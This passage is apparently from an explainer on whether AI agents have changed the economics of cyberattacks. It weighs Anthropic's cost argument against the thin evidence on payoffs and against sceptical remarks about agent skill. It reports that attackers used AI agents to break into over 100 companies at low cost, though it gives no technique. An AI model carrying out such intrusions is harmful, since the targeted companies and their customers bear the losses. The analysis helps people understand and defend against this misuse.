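Anthropic argues that AI has changed the economics of attacks, though it describes the attacks themselves as familiar. It writes that AI models working in parallel now do the labour that once set well-resourced operations apart. By its account, AI lowers the cost and skill needed for each campaign but leaves the potential payoffs "largely unchanged". Targets that were barely worth attacking then become profitable, and attackers have a reason to run more attacks with less attention to each. Realtid's *Hackare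 lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* draws the same lesson from Fagerland's case, describing the economics as new but not the weaknesses.

There is good evidence that AI agents cost attackers little compared with a team's wages. Two investigators, working from different attackers' servers, estimated AI bills of thousands of dollars for campaigns that compromised dozens of companies or more. Even if the actual bills were several times higher, they would still be low compared with those wages.

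The claim about payoffs has much less support, because nobody has reported what any of these attackers earned. Anthropic knows what some of them demanded, and Gambit knows what one of them stole. Payoffs might also fall as more people use agents. If several thieves each steal 600,000 card records, the price of a record could drop. Companies that see attacks more often may also fix the weaknesses that made them easy to attack.

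Butts is more sceptical about how good the agents are. He told NDTV in an interview that state attackers were experimenting with AI but were "still far away from the best humans". He gave no evidence, and Microsoft sells defences against these attacks, but his remark is consistent with Unit 42's finding that the techniques were mostly old. It also doesn't contradict Anthropic's argument about costs. A criminal attacking a hundred small shops doesn't need the best hacker and couldn't afford to hire one for each shop, though a spy targeting one particular ministry might prefer an expert to any number of agents.
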